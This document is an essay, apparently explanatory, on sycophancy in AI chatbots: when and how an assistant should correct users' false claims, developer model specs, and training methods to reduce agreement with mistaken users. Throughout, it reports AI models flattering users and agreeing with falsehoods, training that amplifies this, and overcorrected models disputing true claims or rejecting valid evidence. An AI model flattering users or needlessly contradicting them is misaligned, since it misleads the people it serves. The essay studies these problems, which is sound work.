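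All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes a Rochester Institute of Technology test of five model families (Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini). Each model produced true and false statements, checked them, and then faced a user who insisted the false ones were true. The researchers' account in The Laconia Daily Sun ranks Claude as the most resistant, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close behind and Gemini and DeepSeek further back. The researchers don't know what causes the differences. The statements were about films and novels, where few users have loyalties to defend.

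### What agreement does to users

Sycophancy would do less harm if users took it into account. Suppose a user is 50% sure of a claim and asks an assistant that agrees with 95% of true claims. If it also agrees with 20% of false ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If it agrees with 65% of false ones, as the assistant in the worked example did after training, her confidence should rise only to 59%. A user who mistakes the second assistant for the first will be 83% sure when she should be 59% sure. She sees only her own conversations, so she is unlikely to work out how often it agrees with people who are wrong.

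*Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites a 2025 experimental study by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and makes people overconfident. More extreme attitudes are a different harm from hardened misperceptions, because an attitude can become more extreme without any factual belief becoming less accurate. Overconfidence is closer to a hardened misperception, because people who are too sure of their beliefs have less reason to check them.

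In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about quarrels with 1,604 people across two preregistered experiments. In one, participants read about a conflict and then an AI response that either endorsed their actions or took the majority view of the case. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with one of two chatbots. The researchers had built one chatbot to be sycophantic and checked that it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

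The sycophantic replies left people less inclined to repair the relationship and more inclined to depend on AI. The experiments measured only these intentions and did not check whether people later apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the franker one encouraging people to make up. This hardly matters to a developer, who is choosing between those two kinds of assistant.

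Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is also partly a question of values, and the chatbot heard only one side. The quiz-maker's mistake is simpler, since anyone can look up where Obama was born. But the same habit of siding with the user is present in both cases. An assistant that sides with her against her brother-in-law and agrees that Obama was born in Kenya might leave her surer of the claim and less willing to hear him out.

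People often like it when an assistant agrees with them, which makes the problem harder to correct. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release are one example. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also reports that people rated GPT-4o more positively, and trusted AI more afterward, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. This is weaker evidence about agreement, because those participants were unsure about their theories, and later experiments with newer models did not repeat the pattern. Still, when users do reward agreement and developers train on their ratings, each round of training can strengthen the assistant's habit of agreeing.

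### Set against the fear of backfire

A developer worried about backfire would have to show that correcting people does more damage than agreeing with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction lowers belief in a false claim by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 in most people and raises it by 2 points in the rest, while silence changes nothing and agreement raises belief by half a point. On average, correction does better than silence if it backfires in fewer than a third of people, and better than agreement if it backfires in fewer than half. The large correction experiments show no sign of backfire on anything like that scale.

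The half-point is the least certain figure in this calculation. When researchers had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them by 12 to 14 points out of 100, but it was making a sustained case to undecided people. Agreeing with a passing remark would probably raise belief by less. Research on sycophantic AI is also about as new as backfire research was in 2010 and deserves the same caution until other teams have repeated it, though its samples are much larger than the 130 students in the first Iraq experiment.

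Even if the assistant's agreement didn't change the quiz-maker's belief, she would still lose the chance to find out that she was wrong. And if the assistant puts "Kenya" on the answer sheet as Obama's birthplace, everyone at the table will hear it read out as the correct answer, including relatives who had never thought about where he was born.

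## Which claims should an assistant contradict?

An assistant would be tiresome if it disputed every mistake, but if it never did, the quiz-maker's family would come away with the false belief that Obama was born in Kenya. A simple rule can show what the decision to dispute a mistake depends on, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its quantities for a real assistant.

### A rule for deciding

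Let q be the chance that the assistant is right about the claim. Let v be the value of moving the user towards the truth, which depends on how far she is likely to move and how much the mistake matters. If the assistant is wrong, assume that it does an equal amount of harm. Let c be the cost of interrupting, such as lost time and annoyance. If silence is worth zero, contradicting her is worth, on average:

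q × v − (1 − q) × v − c = (2q − 1) × v − c

For positive v, this is above zero when:

q > ½ + c ÷ (2v)

With v at 10 and c at 2, the assistant should speak up if it is more than 60% sure. If c is 6, perhaps because the user is upset or in a hurry, it should be more than 80% sure. If c is larger than v, the threshold is above 100%, so the assistant shouldn't speak up even if it is certain.

The large experiments put v above zero for most people, so contradicting them can be worthwhile. If backfire were normal, v would be negative, because a true correction would leave people further from the truth. With v at −3 and c at 2, contradicting the quiz-maker would then be worth −5 even if the assistant were certain, and it would do better to keep quiet. Resistance is a weaker reason for silence because it shrinks v without making it negative. A correction that barely moves someone can still be worthwhile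 if the mistake is dangerous.

The assistant also has to estimate q for the cases where it and the user disagree, and it is right less often in those cases than it is overall. Suppose the assistant is right about 95% of true-or-false claims on some subject, users are right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree on 140 out of 1,000 claims. The user is wrong about 95 of those and the assistant about 45, so q is only 68%, which is above the 60% threshold but below the 80% one.

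On personal matters, the user is more likely to be right than the assistant. If the assistant guesses facts about a user's family correctly 60% of the time and the user is right 99% of the time, the assistant will be right in fewer than 2% of their disagreements. It can be more confident about Obama's birthplace because the public record is so clear.

### From settled facts to fiction

The table applies the rule to five remarks, with invented numbers.

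| Remark | v | c | Confidence needed | Assistant's confidence (q) | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics will clear up my cold" | 10 | 2 | 60% | 99% | Correct it |
| "Obama was born in Kenya" | 6 | 3 | 75% | 99% | Correct it |
| "Raising the minimum wage costs jobs" | 6 | 3 | 75% | 55% | Describe the disagreement |
| "How far from a 5G tower should I live to avoid radiation?" | 8 | 1 | 56% | 97% | Correct the assumption |
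| "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon", said while asking for a spreadsheet formula | 1 | 2 | 150% | 99% | Let it pass |

The claim that antibiotics treat colds is an easy case. Colds are viral, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and someone who believes otherwise may take medicine that won't help.

The Kenya claim is just as settled, but it is associated with a political party. That may lower v, because political fact-checks tend to change people's beliefs less, and raise c, because the user may feel that the assistant is taking sides. It doesn't lower q, because a fact is no less certain when one party's supporters dislike it. The assistant should therefore word the correction carefully rather than stay silent. The mistake also matters more than usual here because other people will hear the quiz answer. The assistant could write the ten questions and add, "Obama was born in Honolulu,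 Hawaii, so I've put that as the answer to question 4."

The minimum wage is different because the evidence is in dispute. An assistant that is only 55% sure the user is wrong should not tell her that she is. If the point bears on her request, it can still help by saying, "Economists disagree about this. Some studies find job losses and others find little effect, and the size of the increase matters." If she had claimed that no serious economist disagrees with her, the assistant could have contradicted that, because it can be nearly certain that some do.

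Many political statements combine a factual claim with a judgement. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on warnings about biased chatbots, one of the six economic misconceptions began "Trade deficits are bad", followed by a prediction that factories would shrink and jobs would leave. Evidence can bear on the prediction, but whether trade deficits are bad also depends on what someone wants from an economy. Of the 2,414 people first recruited, 93% held at least one of the six beliefs, so an assistant that disputed everything most academic economists reject would contradict nearly everyone on something.

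The rule doesn't apply to pure value judgements, such as the view that rich people should pay more tax, because q has no meaning without a fact to be right about. The assistant can still offer arguments if the user wants them. When a user gives a factual reason for a value judgement, the assistant can correct the reason and leave the conclusion alone. If someone wants to cut American foreign aid because they think it takes up a quarter of the federal budget, the assistant can point out that the share is usually about 1%.

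Correcting a false assumption in a question has little downside because the correction answers the question. Giving a safe distance from a 5G tower would imply that being closer is dangerous. A better reply would be: "You don't need to keep a special distance. The radio waves from 5G towers are normally far below international safety limits in places where people live." By contrast, the spreadsheet user's mistake about the Great Wall doesn't affect her task. If she were writing a geography lesson, v would be much higher and the assistant should correct the same remark.

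A writer who puts a false statement in fiction isn't claiming that it's true. If a novelist wants a character who insists that Obama was born in Kenya, the assistant should write the character well, without adding a correction. A persuasive essay for a debating class is similar, since everyone knows that it argues one side. A letter to a local newspaper is harder, because readers will take its claims as fact. If the letter relies on a false one, the assistant should tell the user outside the letter and offer an argument that doesn't need it.

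### When the user objects

An objection should change the assistant's answer only as far as it changes the assistant's confidence in that answer. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of a correction, and the user replies that it is wrong. If people object to half of all true corrections and to 90% of mistaken ones, the assistant should now be 91% sure (0.475 ÷ 0.520). A second "you're wrong" from the same person should hardly lower its confidence further.

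Evidence, however, can justify withdrawing a correction. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident, and the user produces a document that would turn up in 80% of the cases where the assistant was mistaken and 2% of those where it was right. The assistant's confidence should fall to 32% (0.019 ÷ 0.059), and it should withdraw the correction and thank the user. The hard part is distinguishing real evidence from fabricated evidence, which misled models in the UNESCO tests, though an assistant with a search tool can look for the document.

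An assistant can keep its position without convincing the user. Once the quiz-maker has read the correction and rejected it, repeating it would probably gain little and annoy her more, so v falls and c rises. The assistant can state once more that Obama was born in Hawaii, offer to leave the question out of the quiz, and continue with the other nine, but it shouldn't pretend that she has persuaded it.

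### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published rules have moved towards correcting people. In May 2024, the company released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults, but also "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user says the Earth is flat. The assistant should give the scientific consensus, then drop the subject when the user insists.

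By February 2025 the aim was to "seek the truth together" with users, according to the technology site techyes. It also reported that the model should politely correct a false statement someone makes while asking a question. That covers the question about 5G towers and nearly covers the quiz-maker's remark.

Some beliefs need gentler handling. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells models to acknowledge what a distressed or possibly delusional user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief". In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The model mentions that minds can find patterns in coincidences and asks about times when the pattern failed, without agreeing with the belief or flatly denying it. If the user is distressed, the recommended reply suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. Caution makes sense here because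 the findings on backfire come mostly from survey participants rating ordinary claims, and so offer little guidance.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version rests on five values, two of which bear directly on corrections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

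A correction can serve both of these values, because the quiz-maker can't make an informed choice about her answer sheet without knowing that "Kenya" is wrong. Under the new text, the model may raise an overlooked fact and help the user reflect, but the decision stays with the user. A model that decides for itself what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

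Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several principles support, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For corrections, an example about a flat Earth would have this weakness, while one about rent control or a half-true statistic would be more useful.

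In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinions. That reticence is meant for disagreements over values or unclear evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if some people won't like it.

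Google's guidelines for its Gemini app similarly favour presenting several points of view when neither facts nor expert consensus can settle a question. In its published standing instructions from May 2025, xAI told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. This affects q more than it affects the rule. An assistant that gives official sources less weight will be less sure of some corrections, though it should still be confident when a document such as a birth certificate settles the question.

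Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. OpenAI already had a Model Spec when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and *SpecEval* (2025) uses this example to show the gap between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. OpenAI has since built its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

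### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments have also begun to set rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards ideological dogmas; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

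In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts. Reuters, in a headline that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, described the guidance as requiring AI vendors to measure political bias.

The truth-seeking principle supports correcting users on settled facts, whichever party dislikes the correction. The difficulty is deciding what counts as ideology. The government is both the customer and a participant in many of the disputes, so a company that wants its business may decide it is safer not to correct users on facts associated with a political party.

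A crude measure of bias could have the same effect. Going by the December 2016 poll that Nyhan cites, an assistant that corrected everyone who believed that millions of illegal votes had been cast would have contradicted Trump's supporters more than twice as often as Clinton's. If it corrected everyone who believed the false claim that Russia had tampered with the vote tallies, it would have contradicted Clinton's supporters more than five times as often as Trump's. A test that counted only how often each side was contradicted could indicate bias in either case, even though the assistant applied the same standard to everyone.

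A reputation for taking sides can make corrections less effective, however. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning about partisan bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. If that lowers v from 10 to 7.2, the confidence needed for a correction rises from 60% to 64% when c is 2, and from 80% to 92% when c is 6. People who saw the warning were also less willing to have AI challenge their political and economic opinions again (*d* = −0.20). Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. An assistant that volunteers political opinions may therefore find it harder to correct factual errors later, which is a practical reason not to volunteer them.

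### Objections to correcting people

The obvious worry is that the assistant may be wrong, and chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. The simple rule allows for this, but it assumes that a mistaken correction does only as much harm as a good one does good. If the harm is w instead, the assistant should speak up when:

q > (w + c) ÷ (v + w)

With v at 10, c at 2 and w at 20, the threshold rises from 60% to 73%. Some mistakes would be far worse. Talking a user out of avoiding penicillin could kill her if she really is allergic, so an assistant should need overwhelming evidence before trying. But doubt about a correction doesn't justify agreeing with the user. An assistant that isn't sure where someone was born has no more reason to put the user's answer on the sheet than its own, and it can say that it isn't sure.

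Expert consensus can also be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that bacteria were a major cause. An assistant built in 1980 would have told them they were mistaken, but it would also have contradicted many people with worse theories. Consensus usually deserves more trust than a typical dissenter, though by a smaller margin in young fields and where experts have often changed their minds. If an assistant gives its evidence as well as its verdict, its mistakes are easier to find. It should also check for newer findings, since experts may have changed their views after its training ended.

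Another objection is that the user never asked to be corrected. This is a strong objection to correcting the Great Wall remark but a weaker one for the quiz, because someone who wants an answer sheet presumably wants the right answers on it. If the assistant tells her a fact, she can also ignore it, which she couldn't do if it secretly replaced her question. Users should be able to turn down unrequested corrections, much as they might ask a friend to stop fixing their grammar. Such a request raises c, but it doesn't oblige the assistant to state falsehoods as facts, and a serious danger can still justify an interruption.

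The hardest objection concerns scale. A friend who corrects the quiz-maker affects one family, but a developer decides how an assistant behaves with hundreds of millions of users. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, and about one in 500 conversations involves misinformation, as in the WildChat sample, then one company's policy affects what people hear about a false claim in a million conversations a week. If the assistant has a fact wrong, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who raises it, whereas a million friends would make different mistakes and some would catch each other's.

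OpenAI itself opposes concentrated control of AI, and argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps outsiders criticise them, and competition lets users switch to another model. These are only partial remedies, because the company still writes the rules and rival models may share the same errors. Government control wouldn't remove the problem either, because it would give the influence to whoever holds office.

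A company still influences users when its assistant stays silent. Training the assistant to let false claims pass is a choice that affects the same million conversations, and if the assistant agrees with the claims, the company helps spread them. The objection is most persuasive on questions like the minimum wage, where a slight lean in every answer could shift public opinion without anyone noticing. It is much less persuasive on Obama's birthplace, which anyone who doubts the assistant can look up.

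## How should a correction be worded?

Much of the practical advice on wording comes from Lewandowsky and colleagues' *Debunking Handbook* (2020) and the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (October 2025). Both recommend explaining why a claim is false. The *Handbook* also sets out an order for the parts of a correction, but the 2025 statement concludes that order makes little difference. The experiments behind this advice suggest that giving a reason matters a good deal and order and tone matter much less.

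### Giving a reason

The reason given in a correction can be short. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes experiments in which corrections of up to 140 characters worked better if they explained the mistake than if they only called the claim false. In another experiment, explanations of about 500 characters (roughly 80 words) also worked better than simply calling the claim false. Similarly, in the election-fraud dialogues, telling people they were wrong without giving evidence had no measurable effect on their certainty.

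More explanation doesn't always help. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) found that people on social media responded similarly to simple and more detailed corrections. There is also little evidence that extra arguments do harm. A review by Lewandowsky et al. (2012) advised using few arguments because a simple myth might be more attractive than a complicated rebuttal. But according to the *Handbook*, only one study had tested this directly by 2020, and it found that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further.

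Lewandowsky and colleagues also recommend replacing a false cause with a true one that explains as much and is no more complicated. In the story of the warehouse fire, for example, the correction could blame an arsonist instead of the flammable liquids. The supporting experiments mostly use invented events, for which a researcher can always supply another cause. Many real claims aren't about causes. With the quiz-maker, the nearest equivalent is to explain how the mistake may have arisen, by mentioning that Obama's father was Kenyan.

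### Fact first or myth first?

The *Handbook* sets out a correction in four steps: state the fact, mention the myth once, explain how it misleads, and repeat the fact. The fact comes first so that it frames the rest. The opposite order, myth then fact, also has a rationale, because people often remember best what they read last.

*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared the two orders in four experiments. Four of the six researchers had also helped write the *Handbook*.

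| Participants | Corrections | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans | About 560 words on climate change | Immediately | No overall difference; fact-first did better on one question |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Video lectures on climate change | At the end of the course | No difference |
| 99 Mechanical Turk workers | About 65 words each on flu, alcohol and other topics | Immediately | No difference |
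| 197 Australian undergraduates | The same short corrections | After one or three weeks | Myth-first did slightly better |

The exception in the first experiment was a question about what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read this fact before the myth put the figure at 89% on average, compared with 77% for those who read the myth first. The *Handbook* recommends opening with the fact only when it is clear and memorable, as "97%" is. But this result is less reliable because it rests on a single question.

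In the last experiment, the correction's format had an effect size of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the comparison also included the topic on which each person had seen no correction, the effect size rose to 0.28. Whether people saw a correction therefore mattered far more than its format.

These experiments didn't quite test the format the *Handbook* recommends, which repeats the fact after the myth. The short fact-first corrections put the myth last. One explained how alcohol disturbs sleep and then ended, "It is a MYTH that alcohol promotes sleep." The small advantage for myth-first corrections may therefore show only that a correction shouldn't end with the myth.

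Swire-Thompson and colleagues also tried stating the facts without the myth, which worked no better than putting the myth first. Such results, and the failed attempts to find familiarity backfire, have changed the advice. The 2012 review told communicators to avoid repeating a myth. The *Handbook* recommends repeating it once, just before the correction, and the consensus statement accepts a brief repetition if the correction is more prominent. An assistant has a further reason to name the claim, because a user who made several claims may not otherwise know which one was wrong.

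A correction should also include true information about the topic. In the last experiment, people rated true statements about a topic as less believable after reading only debunked myths about it than after reading nothing about it. The researchers suspect their test exaggerated this effect because it asked about true and false claims on the same topic together.

### Whose word to cite

The consensus statement recommends correcting people through sources they trust, including religious, political and community leaders. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that a source's trustworthiness may matter more than its expertise, but that neither may matter much if readers pay little attention to the source.

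Expertise made no clear difference in *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 experiment with about 100 users of the social network X. Some saw fact-checks by experts and others saw Community Notes, which ordinary users write. Both reduced confidence in false claims by about the same amount, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate difference.

An unexpected source is someone who would normally be glad if the claim were true. The evidence on whether citing one helps is mixed, as the research on partisan fact-checkers showed. For the quiz-maker, the obvious choice is Donald Trump, who said in 2016 that Obama was born in the United States. Citing him takes half a sentence and may make the correction look less partisan. The assistant should still mention the birth certificate, because Trump's opinion isn't evidence of where Obama was born.

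### Polite or blunt?

A correction's tone seems to have little effect on belief. The consensus statement reports that corrections worked equally well whether they were rude, neutral or affirming. Martel and colleagues found little difference between direct corrections and hedged ones. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword by reducing the perceived accuracy* tested 6,621 people in Britain, Germany and Italy and found no evidence that stronger corrections had a different effect from weaker ones. It also showed that wrongly correcting a true post makes people doubt the post.

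These results don't mean an assistant can be rude. In social media research, participants often watch one stranger correct another, so the rudeness isn't directed at them. If an assistant insults a user, the user may close the window before reading the evidence, or never mention a doubtful belief to it again. A rating of belief taken straight after the correction wouldn't detect either reaction. The main reasons for politeness are therefore ordinary decency and wanting people to come back.

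### Detail and confidence in AI answers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested the wording of AI answers. Their 304 American participants each rated 24 statements, half of them factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading an AI answer about each one. They used a slider from 0 to 100 that didn't allow 50, so everyone had to take a side. The AI was always right about the factual statements, but participants didn't know that.

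Low-detail answers contained one fact and one source, while high-detail answers contained at least two of each, plus at least two statistics. Each answer's tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly").

| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's position | Trials in which belief moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
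| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The paper's text gives the last percentage as 45.1%, but that figure can't be right. Each tone appeared in about 2,432 trials, and the paper's table lists 425 movements away from the AI after emphatic answers, or 17.5%. A rate of 45.1% would also have raised the overall rate to about 28%, whereas Wu and colleagues report 19.3%. Emphatic answers therefore didn't drive people away. People moved away from the AI slightly more often after hedged answers than after the others.

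The results for detail contain another misprint. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for both low-detail and high-detail answers. The average across all trials was about 13.1, so if low-detail answers moved people by 11.6 points, high-detail answers must have moved them by about 14.7. That fits the paper's finding that detail had a statistically significant advantage.

In a study by Wu and colleagues, neutral and emphatic answers both moved beliefs significantly further than hedged ones, but only neutral answers made people significantly more likely to change sides. The researchers suggest that overconfidence puts people off. But they compared each tone only with hedging, so the difference between neutral and emphatic answers could be due to chance.

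The overall 19.3% is not a backfire rate either. In about 10% of trials, participants misunderstood which side the AI was on. They moved away from its real position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the rest, so misunderstandings account for more than a third of the wrong-way movements. Nobody rated the statements twice without seeing an AI answer, so there is no way to tell how many of the other wrong-way movements were noise. The AI also often agreed with the participant's first answer, and participants who moved away from the AI's position in those cases weren't resisting a correction.

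The misunderstandings are probably the most useful finding for an assistant, because they suggest that a correction should make it obvious whether the claim is true or false. The results also favour a plain tone when the assistant is sure. When it isn't sure, it should say so even if hedging makes it less persuasive, because otherwise it would be persuading people of things it doesn't know. The factual statements were on subjects like the location of the 2016 Olympics, so the effects might differ for politically charged facts.

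### Fitting the argument to the person

The 2012 review recommended affirming people's worldview and identity to make corrections feel less threatening. This was meant to prevent worldview backfire, which now looks rare. Affirmation might still reduce resistance, but there is little evidence for this. One successful correction of myths about autism treatments included self-affirmation, but it was about ten pages long and had five other features, such as warnings and graphics, so we can't tell which of them helped.

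Hopkins and colleagues tested this more directly in the first of their election-fraud experiments. One chatbot fitted its arguments to the person's claim. Another had both the claim and a summary of the person's values, with instructions to work the values in without revealing that it had been given them. The experiment therefore tested whether values add anything to an argument that already addresses the claim.

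Appealing to people's values did not make a chatbot's corrections more effective. The chatbot that used only the claim lowered certainty by 2 points more than the one that also used values, with a margin of error from 0.8 points in the other direction to 4.7 points in its favour. Appealing to values could therefore have helped by about a point at most. An assistant that secretly uses what it knows about someone's values to change their mind is also manipulating them. Answering the reason a person gave doesn't raise this problem.

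### One correction in two versions

Suppose the mechanic whose neighbours think climate change is a hoax asks an assistant to write a newsletter about air-conditioning repairs. He wants it to begin by saying that the climate has always changed naturally, so the recent warming must be natural too. The assistant could reply:

> "That's a myth spread by climate deniers. I've left it out."

Or it could reply:

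> "I'd change the first line, because humans are causing the recent warming. You're right that the climate changed long before cars, but natural causes in the past don't rule out a different cause now. Satellites measure less heat escaping to space at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs, and the upper atmosphere is cooling while the air below it warms. A hotter sun would warm both. Exxon's own scientists predicted warming from fossil fuels decades ago. You could start with 'Is your air conditioning ready for summer?' instead."

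The second version differs from the first in several ways, with varying support.

| What the second version does | Support |
|---|---|
| Gives reasons | Good evidence from many experiments |
| Names the real cause of the warming | Evidence mostly from invented stories |
| Includes several specific facts | The AI experiment favours detail, but its factual statements were on subjects like the Olympics |
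| Cites an oil company's scientists | Divided evidence on unexpected sources |
| States the fact before the myth | Judgement; order made little difference in experiments |
| Acknowledges what he got right | Judgement |
| Doesn't call anyone a denier | Mostly judgement; tone had little effect on belief |
| Suggests another first line | Judgement |

Nobody has tested these two replies against each other. If the mechanic wanted a shorter answer, the assistant could cut the sentence about Exxon first and keep at least one measurement, since giving reasons has the strongest support in the table. It should also keep the new first line, because he asked for a newsletter.

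## How can a model be trained to disagree when it should?

Training an assistant to disagree more often could stop it from agreeing that Obama was born in Kenya. But the assistant might then also dispute what the quiz-maker says about her brother-in-law, or correct her when she is right. A contradiction is needless if the disputed claim is true, reasonable or not a matter of fact. A fair test of any training method has to count needless contradictions as well as the false claims that the assistant lets pass.

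### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose model A disputes 60% of users' false claims and 2% of their true ones, while model B disputes 95% and 30%. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, A is right 79% of the time (the average of 60 and 98) and B 82.5% (the average of 95 and 70). But most of what people tell an assistant is probably true. If 90% of their claims are true, A is right 94.2% of the time and B only 72.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 such claims.

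| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims disputed, out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| True claims disputed, out of 900 | 18 | 270 |
| Claims handled correctly | 942 | 725 |
| Share of disputes that are justified | 77% | 26% |

B handles more claims correctly than A only if fewer than about 56% of them are true. It could still be the better model where missing a falsehood does much more harm than a needless contradiction. B catches 35 more false claims than A but disputes 252 more true ones, so the harm would have to be more than seven times as great. That might be so for drug doses but is unlikely for a family quiz. Users might also learn to ignore B, since about three-quarters of its objections are mistaken.

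### Making the user's opinion uninformative

A model can learn the wrong lesson from examples that are all correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training on arithmetic problems, such as finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. The user always gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. Models trained this way learn to confirm users' answers even when they are wrong. If the users had always been wrong, a model could have learned to object to every answer.

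The usual remedy is to train the model on examples in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer. In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on example answers) with synthetic data in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a similar set of 1,000 examples for preference training. Each trivia question appeared twice, once from a user who believed a wrong answer and once from a user who believed the right one. The preferred reply corrected the first user and agreed with the second, so that the model would not learn to disagree every time.

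Such examples still don't teach a model to tell a bare assertion from evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models respond to each. In one test, the model answered correctly, and a user then suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the other, the model answered incorrectly and then received a reference note that supported the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

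Preference training made models better at withstanding pressure in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to accept good evidence on at least one measure. Some of these drops were small, but on one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often and accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to withstand pressure and to accept good evidence helped, though it failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations.

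### Scoring accuracy separately

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Developers can therefore try to reduce sycophancy by changing the scores, for instance by judging a reply's accuracy separately from how much people like it.

In the earlier worked example, a bonus of 0.2 for agreeing raised a model's agreement with false remarks from 20% to 65%. Suppose the developer keeps the bonus but deducts 0.5 from any reply that gets the fact wrong. Agreeing with a false remark then scores 0.3 less than correcting it, and with β still at 0.1, the model agrees with only about 1% of false remarks. If the developer instead deducts 0.5 for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right, the model corrects false remarks just as often. But if it agreed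 with 95% of true remarks before training, it will now agree with only 49%.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a method that rewards models for reaching the correct answer and for each reasoning step that reduces their uncertainty about it. The researchers compared SMART with other methods, including fine-tuning on synthetic examples that discourage agreement with mistaken users. They also measured how models responded to users who were right, by having a simulated user suggest the right answer after a model had answered wrongly and add "I am not sure".

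The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before any of this training, it answered 56.7% of questions correctly when the user expressed no opinion and 11.5% when the user stated a wrong one.

| Method | Correct when the user was wrong | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
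| Reward for the final answer only | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at resisting wrong users, but it then rejected most valid corrections. Two other models accepted only 27% and 35% of valid corrections after the same fine-tuning. Beigi and colleagues don't report acceptance rates before training, so the nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change the model itself. An ideal model wouldn't necessarily accept every valid correction, since a hesitant suggestion is weak evidence. SMART did best at both resisting wrong users and accepting valid corrections, but it needs questions with known answers, which are easier to find for trivia than for disputes about the minimum wage.

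### The same answer for every user

In consistency training, the developer asks a model a question without any user opinion, saves its answer, and then trains it to give the same answer when a user has stated a view, so no answer key is needed. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried this on five Google models. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time after training, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by about one point.

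The training answers need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its knowledge score fell from 90% to 66%. After preference training, the rate at which Gemini avoided wrong answers fell to 73%.

However, consistency training can only preserve the answers a model already gives. If a model answers "Kenya" when asked where Obama was born, even when the user has expressed no opinion, the training will teach it to give everyone that answer. The method also trains the model to disregard the user's view, which suits a question about Obama's birthplace but not one about the user's own family. Irpan and colleagues tested models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, so their sycophancy score doesn't measure how often a model contradicts users who are right. They warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

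### Written principles

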